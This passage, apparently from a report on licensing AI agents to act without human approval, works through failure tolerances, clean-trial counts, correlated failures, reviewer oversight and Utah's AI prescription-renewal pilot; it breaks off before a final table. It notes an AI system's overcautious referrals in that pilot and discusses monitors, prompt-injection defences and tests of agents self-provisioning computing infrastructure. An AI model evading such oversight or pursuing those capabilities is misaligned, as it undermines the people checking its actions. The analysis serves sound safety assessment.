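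Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, sets out how failure and harm are related. *R-BED* is a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and Srivastava has not yet tested it in practice. It divides the expected loss from one action into three factors:

$$\text{expected loss} = q \times h \times s$$

Here q is the probability that the action fails, h is the probability that a failure does harm before anything stops it, and s is the average size of that harm. Srivastava requires the operator to fix the acceptable failure rate before the test. If the agent acts n times a day and the body will accept an expected loss of B a day, the tolerance is

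$$\varepsilon = \frac{B}{n\,h\,s}$$

In this example, an agent acts equally often in two classes and fails on 1 percent of its actions in each. In one class it edits documentation, and a bad edit costs $5 of somebody's time. In the other it repairs and resubmits failed computations, and a bad repair wastes $400 of computing. We assume that every failure does harm and that the licensing body accepts a loss of $10 a day in each class.

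| | Documentation edits | Resubmitted computations |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 100 | 100 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Loss per failure | $5 | $400 |
| Expected loss a day | $5 | $400 |
| Tolerance for a loss of $10 a day | 2% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | 149 | 11,982 |
| Time to collect them | 1.5 days | 120 days |

The same agent's failure rate is half the allowed rate for documentation but 40 times the allowed rate for resubmissions. No single threshold, whether ten approvals or 149, would suit both classes.

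The formula also suggests that limiting the damage from a failure can save far more time in getting a licence than improving the agent. If a program caps computing hours so that a bad resubmission wastes no more than $40, the tolerance rises to one in 400, and the record takes 12 days to collect instead of 120. This agent would still have to improve, because it fails four times as often as the new tolerance allows.

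The cap itself must be tested. Srivastava gives credit for a safeguard only when tests have shown that it works, and suggests causing failures with it switched on and off. In an invented example, 12 of 40 failures do harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. From the raw figures, the safeguard appears to prevent about 96 percent of the harm. Srivastava instead divides the upper bound on the rate with the safeguard by the lower bound on the rate without it, which supports a reduction of only 59 percent.

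### Classes that no record can license

Taneja and Weber's 13 excluded classes include deployment, access to credentials, changes to permissions, destructive commands and the deletion of a repository. They explain that a clean record does not make an unrecoverable action recoverable. Under the zero-failure bound, a tolerance of zero requires infinitely many trials. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* has an even stricter rule for production, where the agent may not delete anything. In development and staging, the agent may delete things with approval.

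A record cannot make an action reversible, but that doesn't justify a tolerance of zero, because people carry out irreversible actions every day and sometimes get them wrong. A better reason to refuse a licence is that a large potential loss can require more trials than the agent could practically complete. Suppose an agent deletes old data sets 100 times a day, and one wrong deletion would cost $100,000. If the body accepts an average loss of $10 a day, the tolerance is one in a million, and the agent needs nearly 3 million clean deletions, which would take 82 years. The body would have to refuse the licence even without a special rule for irreversible actions. It would also have to refuse one for any class of actions that comes up once a month, however harmless, because 59 trials would take almost five years.

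A special rule for irreversible actions matters more when those actions do little harm. Nobody can take back a routine form once it is sent, but a wrong entry may waste only a few minutes. Taneja and Weber exclude all such actions when an agent commits them through a user interface, though a tolerance based on harm might allow some of them. Their rule uses a severity score rather than a test of reversibility, so it also excludes changes to a project's automated build settings. A developer can usually restore these settings, although a build that ran in the meantime may have done lasting damage.

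Srivastava sorts actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those the system can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that are irreversible. The operator chooses one class, and a human must approve actions in that class and all later ones. Srivastava also holds that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. This seems too strong for minor harms such as a misfiled form, but an average loss does not show how large a single loss could be. Losing $100,000 once in 27 years averages about the same as losing $10 a day, but the single loss could close a small company. *R-BED* therefore checks whether the organisation could withstand a severe but plausible failure, however unlikely it is.

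Whether an action is reversible often depends on what else the agent can reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a snapshot controlled by the same account as the original data may be lost along with it. The book recommends that no credential available to the agent be able to delete or alter a backup, even indirectly. An operator who follows this advice can make some irreversible deletions reversible, and so eligible for a licence.

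Some evidence suggests that most mistakes by coding agents are recoverable. The same book cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which 90.5 percent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour required extra effort from users and reduced their trust but did no irreversible harm. Nearly one episode in ten fell outside that group, and the analysis could not include failures that users never noticed.

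### Certifying each action instead

A licence accepts some failures in exchange for removing human approval from a whole class of actions. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) instead proposes a system that checks every action against an explicit policy and sends to a human only the actions it cannot certify. The system allows for small errors in the information the agent acts on.

In one example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record lists a credit check as the source of the score, and the limit for credit checks is 0.60. The score might be out of date by up to 0.10, and it might have come from a sanctions screen instead, which has a limit of 0.52. Either error alone would leave the transaction within its limit. With both errors, the true score could be 0.56 against a limit of 0.52. The system therefore refuses to certify the transaction and passes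 it to a human.

Like other guarantees based on rules, this one needs no clean record. The price is the number of actions left for people to review:

| Setting | Certified | Sent to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Card transactions, exact policy | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| Monitoring data, exact policy | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Policy written as code, learned model of it | 12.3–13.6% | 86.4–87.7% |
| Payment and money-laundering rules, learned model | 2.0–9.2% | 90.8–98.0% |

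In the first two rows, the system checks the policy itself. In the others, it checks a model that has learned the policy from labelled examples. The certificate is then only as reliable as the model, so the developers have to count errors again. For one payment rule, the test produced eight certified approvals, none of them wrong, and the upper bound on the error rate was 32 percent. In another test, it took about 500 to 1,000 audited decisions to bound the rate of wrong approvals at 2.1 percent.

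The guarantee covers each decision separately, not the combined effect of several. It also depends on fresh data. Delattre and colleagues found that risk scores for the same card could drift beyond the assumed 0.10 within about ten seconds. As they allowed older data, the whole system's share of wrong approvals rose from 1.8 to 7.1 percent, even though every certificate was valid for the range of errors it assumed.

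A policy may also cover only some kinds of failure. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, label all data an agent handles as trusted or untrusted. The agent may take a consequential action without approval if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It can also ask the user to vouch for a source. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of each task. On one benchmark, this design cut human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. The policy protects against hidden instructions in emails and web pages, but an agent that relies only on trusted data can still misread it and pay the wrong invoice. Bounding the rate of such mistakes still requires a record of trials.

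A licensing body could combine the two methods by certifying the actions it can and granting a failure-rate licence for the rest. Delattre and colleagues prove that any sound certification system of this kind must refuse the actions closest to the policy's limits, so the uncertified actions include the most delicate ones. They would need a separate record, because a clean record from the whole class would come largely from easier cases and overstate how well the agent handles the uncertified ones.

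## Long runs, correlated failures and sequences of actions

An agent may act thousands of times under one licence. Suppose it has completed 598 clean trials, enough to meet a tolerance of 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, and then performs 1,000 actions unsupervised. If its failure rate is exactly at the tolerance, it will fail five times on average, and the chance that it fails at least once is

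$$1-(1-0.005)^{1000} = 99.3\%$$

When each failure does little harm, the average number of failures matters most, and the licensing body can plan for five. The chance of at least one failure matters more if a single failure would be serious, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong address.

### Limiting the risk over a whole licence

Let m be the number of actions the licence will cover, and r the largest acceptable chance of any failure among them. If the actions are independent, the agent gets through all of them with probability (1−q)^m, so the body needs (1−q)^m to be at least 1−r. The largest q that satisfies this is the tolerance ε for a single action:

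$$\ln(1-\varepsilon) = \frac{\ln(1-r)}{m}$$

Putting this into the formula for the length of a clean record gives

$$N = m\,\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-r)}$$

The table shows the result for a licence of 1,000 actions at 95 percent confidence. At 200 actions a day, this licence lasts five days.

| Acceptable chance of any failure, r | Clean trials needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,322 | 22 days |
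| 10% | 28,434 | 142 days |
| 5% | 58,404 | 292 days |
| 1% | 298,073 | 4 years |

For a 10 percent limit, the record must be about 28 times as long as the licence, so doubling the licence period doubles the record required. That ratio is close to the 29 clean trials needed for a 10 percent tolerance on a single action, because the whole licence period acts as one large trial.

A Bayesian assessor with a uniform prior needs fewer trials. After 8,999 trials without a failure, the chance of completing the next 1,000 without one is 90 percent. This figure averages over the possible values of q, whereas the 28,434 trials support 95 percent confidence that the risk is no more than 10 percent. It also depends heavily on the uniform prior, as the earlier comparison with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) showed.

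Under CBI, failures also limit how long a licence can be. For an 82 percent chance of handling the next 1,000 demands, Salako and Muhammad require a total of 51,882 demands with no failure, 56,634 with one and 81,955 with two. The assessor in their example states no belief that distinguishes between values of q above 10^−4. Once the record contains a failure, the worst-case chance of getting through m more demands therefore can't exceed (1−10^−4)^m, however many successes follow. This limit is 90 percent for 1,000 demands and 37 percent for 10,000. An assessor who wants a longer licence after a failure needs better prior evidence, because more trials can't raise the limit.

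### Errors across many licences

A body that grants many licences also has to consider how many it grants wrongly. The earlier figure of about five in 100 is a worst case, in which the agent's failure rate is just above the tolerance in every class.

Suppose instead that the tolerance is 5 percent and the agent fails 1 percent of the time in 90 classes and 6 percent of the time in the other ten. After tests of 59 trials each, the body will on average grant about 50 licences correctly and 0.26 wrongly. But if the agent fails 6 percent of the time in all 100 classes, the body will on average grant two or three licences, all of them wrongly. The confidence level limits how often an unfit agent passes, but the share of granted licences that are sound also depends on the quality of the agents that developers submit.

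Dividing α equally among K licences, to limit the chance of even one error, costs each class about

$$\frac{\ln K}{\varepsilon}$$

extra trials. At a tolerance of 5 percent, each tenfold increase in the number of licences therefore adds only 45 trials or so per class.

Equal shares require more trials than necessary when tolerances differ, because making a test stricter adds far fewer trials for a class with a high tolerance. Raising a class's share α_i by a small amount saves trials in proportion to 1/(α_i ε_i). The total number of trials is lowest when this saving is the same for every class, so each share should be proportional to 1/ε_i. For example, if two classes have tolerances of 5 percent and 0.1 percent and the total α is 5 percent, equal shares require 72 and 3,688 trials. Shares of 0.1 and 4.9 percent require 136 and 3,015, a saving of about 600. The body has to fix the shares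 before testing, and it may object to giving the class with the lowest tolerance the weaker test.

Dividing α among the classes works whether or not they fail together, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Correlation can still greatly change the pattern of errors. If 100 classes all have failure rates just above their tolerance and each is tested at an undivided α of 5 percent, the average number of wrong licences is about five. If the tests are independent, at least one wrong licence is almost certain. If one shared weakness decides all 100 results, there is about a 5 percent chance of 100 wrong licences and otherwise there are none. A licensing body that expects about five scattered mistakes may not be prepared for 100 at once.

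### Sessions that go wholly right or wholly wrong

This section has so far assumed that failures within a class are independent. A software agent could easily violate this assumption. For example, it might misunderstand a project's file layout at the start of a session and then put every new file in the wrong place, so its later errors would follow from the first.

Take a record of 1,000 clean actions from 20 sessions of 50 actions each. If the actions are independent, the 95 percent upper bound on q is 0.3 percent. If each session goes either wholly right or wholly wrong, the record contains only 20 trials, and the bound is

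$$1-0.05^{1/20} = 13.9\%$$

Less extreme clustering also raises the bound. Suppose each action in a bad session has a 10 percent chance of failing, and good sessions have no failures. A bad session then has a 99.5 percent chance of at least one failure, so 20 clean sessions limit the share of bad sessions to about 14 percent. Since only a tenth of the actions in those sessions fail, the bound on q is 1.4 percent, still almost five times the figure for independent actions.

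The remedy is to test in more sessions instead of longer ones. If the assessor picks one action at random from each of 299 independent sessions and all 299 are correct, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent, however correlated failures are within a session. The licensing body could also treat each session as one demand and license whole sessions, but it would then need to decide what rate of failed sessions to tolerate.

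*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes similar causes in conventional software. An early failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. A program can also receive a run of inputs that it handles badly, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather.

### Adding doubt about independence to the prior

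An assessor who suspects that trials are correlated rarely knows by how much. Salako and Zhao use a model that Klotz published in 1973. It adds one number, λ, to the failure probability q. This is the chance that the next demand fails if the current one has failed. When λ equals q, the trials are independent. When λ is larger, failures come in clusters and so do successes. The probability of a clean record of N demands is

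$$(1-q)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,q}{1-q}\right)^{N-1}$$

An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 299 independent trials without a failure. If failures cluster, so that the probability λ of one failure directly following another is one half, the same agent passes 22 percent of the time, and the test needs 591 trials to bring that chance back to 5 percent. A tester who knew that λ was one half could therefore correct for the clustering by roughly doubling the number of trials.

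But a clean record contains no failures, so it cannot be used to estimate directly what happens after one. In the extreme case, λ is 1 and the formula reduces to 1−q for any N. A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 would then have a 99.9 percent chance of producing a clean record of any length, so a long record would be no better evidence than a single success.

CBI lets the assessor give a small probability to the possibility that the trials are positively correlated. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor starts with a complete prior for q and a 5 percent probability of positive correlation. As clean trials accumulate, the worst-case confidence that q is below one in 10,000 rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that it always tends to zero if the assessor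 gives positive correlation any probability at all. Doubt about negative correlation, where successes and failures tend to alternate, has no noticeable effect.

Their other paper needs only the kind of partial prior used for CBI earlier. Besides the confidence θ that q is at most q₀, the assessor states a probability φ that the trials are positively correlated. The worst prior puts the whole of φ on a system with λ = 1 and a failure rate just above the tolerance. Leaving aside negative correlation, the worst-case confidence that q meets the tolerance is

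$$\frac{\theta(1-q_0)^N}{\theta(1-q_0)^N + (1-\theta-\varphi)(1-\varepsilon)^N + \varphi(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The term in θ shrinks as N grows, but the last term doesn't. The next table applies the formula to an agent with θ at 90 percent, q₀ at one in 10,000 and a tolerance of one in 1,000.

| Doubt about independence, φ | Clean trials to reach 95% | Highest confidence at any length | Clean trials after which confidence drops below 95% |
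|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | Approaches 100% | Never |
| 0.1% | 845 | 99.8% | 38,600 |
| 1% | 1,008 | 98.1% | 15,600 |
| 3% | 2,130 | 95.2% | 4,250 |
| 4% | Never | 94.0% | – |

A 1 percent doubt requires fewer than 200 extra trials, a small increase, but with a 4 percent doubt no clean record can justify the licence. The effect of doubt also grows steeply with the strength of the claim. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the system has passed 100,000 tests and the assessor wants 99 percent confidence. With independent tests, the bound on q is 4.7 in 100,000. They report that a doubt of 0.35 percent raises it to one in ten, about 2,000 times higher.

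More successes can reduce confidence, because an agent with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of getting through 45,000 independent trials without a failure. A failure-free record that long looks more like the result of a test that cannot detect failures. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases might all be easy, or that the oracle might be missing the failures.

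If θ is the assessor's confidence that the system has no faults at all, a long clean record is no longer surprising, and confidence keeps rising as the record grows. It approaches a limit below certainty, which is 98.9 percent when θ is 90 percent and φ is 1 percent. As argued earlier, though, an assessor can hardly claim that a language model has no faults.

A single failure among many successes can help the assessor because it rules out λ = 1, under which the trials would either all succeed or all fail. Confidence can then approach certainty again, although the assessor needs many more successful trials to make up for the failure. But if the initial doubt is too large, with φ at least as large as θ, and all the failures are isolated, the worst-case confidence is zero however many successes follow.

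A licensing body should look directly for the causes of correlation. Salako and Zhao recommend using other evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations before relying on a clean record. A body could feed the oracle some bad edits to confirm that it catches them, and could check that the test tasks include difficult ones. Neither check proves independence, but each gives a reason to lower φ. In the table, a φ of 4 percent leads to no licence, but lowering it to 1 percent allows one after about 1,000 trials.

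The Klotz model simplifies by assuming that only the previous outcome affects the next one and that the strength of the correlation never changes. An agent that carries a mistaken belief through a session and then starts afresh fits neither condition well. The table therefore shows roughly how sensitive the result is, but it shouldn't be used to set the length of a real test.

### Copies of the same model

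A developer can collect trials faster by running many copies of an agent, and can try to catch errors by having one copy check another. How well either method works depends on how often the copies fail together.

Suppose two copies receive the same demand d, and each fails on it with probability f(d), independently of the other's random choices. The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen demand is

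$$\sum_d p(d)\, f(d)^2$$

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of failing on every demand, the chance that two copies both fail on a given demand is one in 10,000. If an agent always fails on one demand in 100 and never on the others, that chance is one in 100, so the second copy catches nothing. Both agents have the same failure rate, q, but the first agent's failures come from the random sampling of output, which varies between copies, while the second's come from something the model has learned, which all copies share.

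The same distinction applies to collecting trials. A hundred copies can provide 100 trials if they work on 100 randomly chosen tasks, but if they all work on the same task, their results are strong evidence about that task and weak evidence about the others. This is why Tunctürk and colleagues also counted substances instead of runs in their chemical test.

Using different models reduces the overlap, but models trained on similar data might well share weaknesses, much as separately written programs do.

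*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) calculates the bound for a system of several components without assuming that they fail independently. For each group of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, it adds up the tests those components have passed without failure. It then divides −ln α by the smallest of these totals, where 1 − α is the confidence level. Suppose three different agents vote on each edit, the majority decides, and each agent has passed 1,000 independent tests without failure. Two wrong votes are enough to produce a wrong decision, so the smallest total is 2,000 and the 95 percent confidence bound is 0.15 percent.

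Treating the agents' failures as independent and multiplying their separate bounds of 0.3 percent would give a bound of about 0.003 percent for the vote. That figure is some 50 times lower, and the 1,000 tests on each agent provide no evidence for the difference. Testing the voting system as a whole would provide that evidence, but supporting a bound of 0.003 percent would take about 100,000 trials without a failure.

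### Harm that takes several steps

A record of single actions can also miss harm that arises only from a sequence. In one of Taneja and Weber's tests of their system for sorting commands, an agent's script downloads a file, makes it executable and then runs it. Together, these commands run unreviewed code from the internet, which the system would put in a severe class if a single command did it, but none of the commands belongs in that class on its own. The system missed all three sequences of this kind, and Taneja and Weber point out that better rules for single commands would not fix the problem.

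Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much a clean test record proves about harm that requires several steps. They divide a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, into milestones that an agent must pass in order. An evaluator places the agent at the start of each milestone and lets it try several times. A "success" is a completed step towards the harmful outcome, so a clean record is one with no successes.

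Their example uses a published test with four milestones, in which two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 model each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. They ask how many attempts an agent could make once deployed before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. Each try at one milestone counts as one attempt.

| Effect of a failed attempt | Approximate chance of completion in m attempts | Attempts allowed |
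|---|---|---|
| The agent returns to the start | m p⁴ | 169 |
| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | (m p)⁴ / 24 | 10 |

In the middle column, p is the chance of success at each milestone, and the approximations hold when successes are rare. If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a run can start at about m points and has probability p⁴ at each, so the risk is about mp⁴. If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can fall anywhere among the m attempts. There are about m⁴/24 ways to choose their positions, so the risk grows with the fourth power of m.

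The numbers are calculated from the largest p consistent with the record. An agent with an 8.8 percent chance at every milestone would fail all 40 attempts 2.5 percent of the time, and unequal chances that fit the record equally well would have a smaller product. With a full reset, a run of four successes can start at 166 points in 169 attempts, so the chance of such a run is at most 166 × 0.088⁴, or just under 1 percent. A more exact computer calculation shows that the chance stays below 1 percent for up to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, its chance of at least four successes is about 0.8 percent in ten attempts, 1.2 percent in eleven and over 99.9 percent in 169.

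If a harm takes a single step, 40 trials with no success cannot support a 1 percent limit on the risk from even one attempt, because the success rate could still be as high as 8.8 percent. The same trials support a much lower limit if the harm requires four successful steps in a row. The difference grows with the length of use. To limit the risk of a four-step harm to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 test attempts with no success if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none.

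Many real tasks fall between these extremes because their checkpoints save some of the progress. Suppose the agent has a probability p of 10 percent of passing each milestone, and the task has three milestones without a checkpoint between them, followed by a checkpoint and one last milestone. The agent typically needs about 1,000 attempts to complete the first stretch but only ten to pass the last milestone. Over a few hundred attempts, the last milestone therefore adds little protection, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that in such cases the evaluator should concentrate its tests on the longer stretch.

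A licensing body can use this result when it designs the agent's environment. Deleting temporary files and replacing credentials after each failed attempt would make the agent start over. This works only if nothing useful survives. An agent that stores notes in a shared folder, or learns which passwords don't work, keeps some of its progress.

The calculation also assumes that an agent's chance of success at a milestone is never higher in use than it was from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. The tests cannot check this assumption, and it could be false if the agent learns from earlier attempts or reaches a milestone with information that the evaluator's setup left out. The model also assumes that there is no other route to the harmful outcome.

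A shared cause can make successes at different milestones dependent, so multiplying their average success rates gives the wrong result even when each rate is correct. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent keeps its progress between attempts. The agent is certain to pass either milestone if a password has leaked and cannot pass either if it hasn't. If passwords leak in 5 percent of cases, the agent will pass each milestone in about 5 percent of fresh tests. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.25 percent chance of completing the task in two attempts. The true chance is 5 percent, because an agent that passes the first milestone has a leaked password and will also pass the second.

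## Evidence collected while a human still approves

A software agent usually builds up its record while a person approves each action, and a licence then removes that approval step. If a physician stops every dangerous prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, patients are not harmed, however many the system proposes. A year without harm would be good evidence about the system and the physician together, but weak evidence about the system alone.

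### Three failure rates

If an agent proposes 10,000 edits, of which 100 are bad, and the reviewer notices 60 of the bad ones, then s, the share of bad proposals that the reviewer notices, is 0.6.

| Rate | Symbol | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the agent proposes | q | 1% |
| Failures the reviewer catches | qs | 0.6% |
| Failures that take effect | q(1−s) | 0.4% |

Without the reviewer, all 100 bad edits would take effect, and the failure rate in use would rise from 0.4 percent to 1 percent. The rate rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), where s is the share of bad edits the reviewer catches. Here s is 0.6, so the factor is 2.5. If the reviewer caught 90 percent of bad edits, the factor would be 10. An accident-free period therefore shows less about what will happen under the licence when the reviewer is more careful.

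A licensing body that counts complaints and incidents measures q(1−s), the rate of failures the approver misses, or less if some go unreported. A body that logs every proposal and counts each rejection as a failure measures qs, the rate of failures the approver catches. If it logs only the actions that went ahead and counts each approval as a success, it cannot measure the failure rate, because the record will show no failures whatever the agent proposes.

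The log should record each proposal before the reviewer sees it. If the reviewer corrects a command before running it and the log keeps only the corrected version, the agent gets credit for the reviewer's work. Rejections should count as failures by default, since a developer could otherwise explain them away one at a time. Reviewers may reject a good edit because their plans have changed. The licensing body can exclude such cases if it sets the rule in advance and the reviewer records the reason at the time.

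Even a complete log can understate the value of q under the licence, because reviewers change what the agent does next. If a user rejects a file placed in the wrong folder and explains why, the agent may put the next 20 in the right place, whereas without review it might have misplaced all 21.

### The bound with an imperfect reviewer

If the reviewer never rejects a good proposal, each proposal leads to a rejection with probability qs. An agent gets through N independent proposals without a rejection with probability (1−qs)^N, so a clean record puts a bound on the product qs, and the bound on q is

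$$q \le \frac{1-\alpha^{1/N}}{s}$$

| Share of failures noticed, s | Bound on q after 299 clean approvals | Clean approvals needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 332 |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 498 |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 2,995 |

If a reviewer notices a bad action with probability s, N approvals provide about as much evidence as N × s trials in which every failure is detected. If the reviewer's attention varies, the equivalent number of trials is roughly the sum of s over all the approvals. Suppose a user notices every bad edit at first, but the chance of noticing one halves with every 100 approvals. The record then never provides more evidence than about 145 fully checked trials, however long the run, and the upper bound on the failure rate q never falls below about 2.1 percent.

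The value of s also varies with the kind of failure. A reviewer may notice every edit that breaks the program but miss every test that would pass no matter what the program does. A clean record from that reviewer gives no bound on the rate of such tests. An automatic oracle has the same problem if it shares the agent's weaknesses. Doctronic's proposal to Utah includes a language model that judges every patient interaction, and a mistaken belief shared by that model and the one it judges would go undetected.

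Reviewers also reject good proposals. Write r for the share of good proposals they reject. The total rejection rate is then

$$qs + (1-q)\,r$$

If a reviewer rejects 1 percent of acceptable proposals (r = 1 percent), an agent that never fails has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 proposals without a rejection. A test that allows no rejections therefore suits an oracle with a clear standard better than a reviewer who uses judgement.

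### Why an approval rate does not give s

The rate at which users approve a coding agent's requests doesn't show how many of its errors they catch. If users approve 95 percent of requests, the agent could be wrong 5 percent of the time with users catching every error, or wrong half the time with users catching one error in ten. It could also never be wrong, with users rejecting 5 percent of good requests.

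To measure s, the licensing body can mix known errors into the reviewer's queue. Suppose it plants 50 bad edits and the reviewer catches 40. The estimate of s is then 0.8, with a 97.5 percent lower confidence bound of 0.66. If the reviewer also approves 299 of the agent's own proposals without rejecting any, qs is at most 1.23 percent with the same confidence. Dividing the upper bound on qs by the lower bound on s gives an upper bound on q of 1.85 percent, with at least 95 percent confidence overall.

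The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, which are often harder to spot than errors invented for a test. Planting errors frequently may also keep reviewers more alert than usual, so the measured s could be too high for the rest of the record.

There is little evidence on s for prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that covering clinicians in ordinary primary care often work through a queue of refill requests with limited review of each patient's recent tests or changes in health, though it acknowledges that precise national data on the depth of these reviews are limited. The office uses this description to argue that ordinary practice sets a modest standard for the AI system to match. The description also implies that a physician's routine approval is a weak test of whether a renewal was right.

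### How the Utah pilot works

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its heading. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a treatment or change a dose.

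The list of eligible medicines has about 190 entries, including contraceptives and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes out |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
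| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* differs from the signed agreement, describing phase two as a check on 10 percent of cases. The agreement is more reliable unless the office has since amended it.

Reports also differ on whether physicians review 250 cases in total or 250 for each class of medicine. The agreement specifies the first 250 patients "processed through the system", with no separate count for each class, so the figure is a total. Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by a Stanford professor of health policy and law, also gives 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, instead reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each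 class and the system then handles that class alone.

Whether the 250 prescriptions are counted per class or in total matters because the list sorts its medicines into at least nine classes. Counting per class would require at least 2,250 prescriptions. With 250 in total, a class that accounts for a tenth of them has only 25 cases, and finding no failures in those 25 does not rule out a failure rate of up to 11.3 percent.

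Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two can start, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Completing 250 patients is not enough on its own. The agreement names the metrics, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no threshold for any of them.

Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. This is a sensible requirement because it keeps denied renewals in the record.

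### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians accepted 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They agreed with 69 percent of the referrals and thought the other 31 percent were overly cautious.

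Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget both give percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The next table shows the counts these percentages would give for 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Physician's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Accepted | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Thought it overly cautious | 87 |

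Of the 1,000 requests, 65 were possible wrongful renewals and 87 were needless referrals. A licence to renew without approval needs a bound on wrongful renewals, and a single agreement rate would combine them with needless referrals.

A needless referral mainly takes up a physician's time and may delay the medicine. That delay can do harm. The office's memorandum cites an estimate linking 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. But a physician still decides the referred case, whereas no physician checks a wrongful renewal made under a licence. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

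Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines in response to the overly cautious decisions. Such tuning would probably turn some needless referrals into correct renewals and some justified referrals into wrongful renewals. The record collected before the tuning couldn't show the proportion of each.

### Reconciling 91 percent and 97 percent

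The state also reported an agreement rate of 97 percent. When the reviewing physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. Both figures are correct, but the higher one counts a recommended renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it.

The second physician looked only at renewals that the reviewing physician had questioned, so the second review could remove failures from the count but never add any. Suppose the second physician had examined all the recommended renewals and questioned 9 percent of them, the same share as the reviewing physician. Both physicians questioned 3 percent, so the second would have questioned another 6 percent that the reviewing physician had accepted. The agreement rate would then be 97 percent if approval from either physician were enough, 91 percent if only the reviewing physician's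 approval counted, and 85 percent if both had to approve.

In *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the licensing board, State of Utah officials report that physicians agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which the two physicians would agree in 88 percent of cases. The similar agreement rates suggest that the system's judgement resembles a typical reviewer's, but they don't show that either is usually right.

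The disagreement also leaves q very uncertain. If only the questions that both physicians raised were justified, about 3 percent of the recommended renewals were wrong, plus any that both would have missed. If all the reviewing physicians' questions were justified, the second physicians recognised only a third of the problems they were shown. If reviewing physicians also notice only a third, s is 1/3, and the 9 percent they caught implies that 27 percent of the recommended renewals were wrong.

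The low end seems more plausible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its status report after about three months, that none of the reported disagreements was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". However, Doctronic supplied the analyses behind this, and they covered only cases where somebody had disagreed.

### What the results show about q

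The earlier bound of 1.2 percent for the pilot assumed 250 clean renewals and a reviewer who misses nothing. But the system refers 28 percent of cases, so 250 patients with one request each would yield only about 180 recommended renewals. This raises the bound to 1.7 percent, or to 2.8 percent if s is 0.6.

Some patients have renewed two or three prescriptions, according to Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder. Renewals for the same patient shouldn't be counted as independent trials, because if the patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, every one of that patient's renewals may be wrong.

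The actual record includes failures. The table gives 95 percent upper bounds for three possible numbers of recommended renewals, assuming that the cases are independent, that their number was fixed in advance and that no failures were missed. The last two columns use the reported percentages, with the resulting counts rounded up to whole cases.

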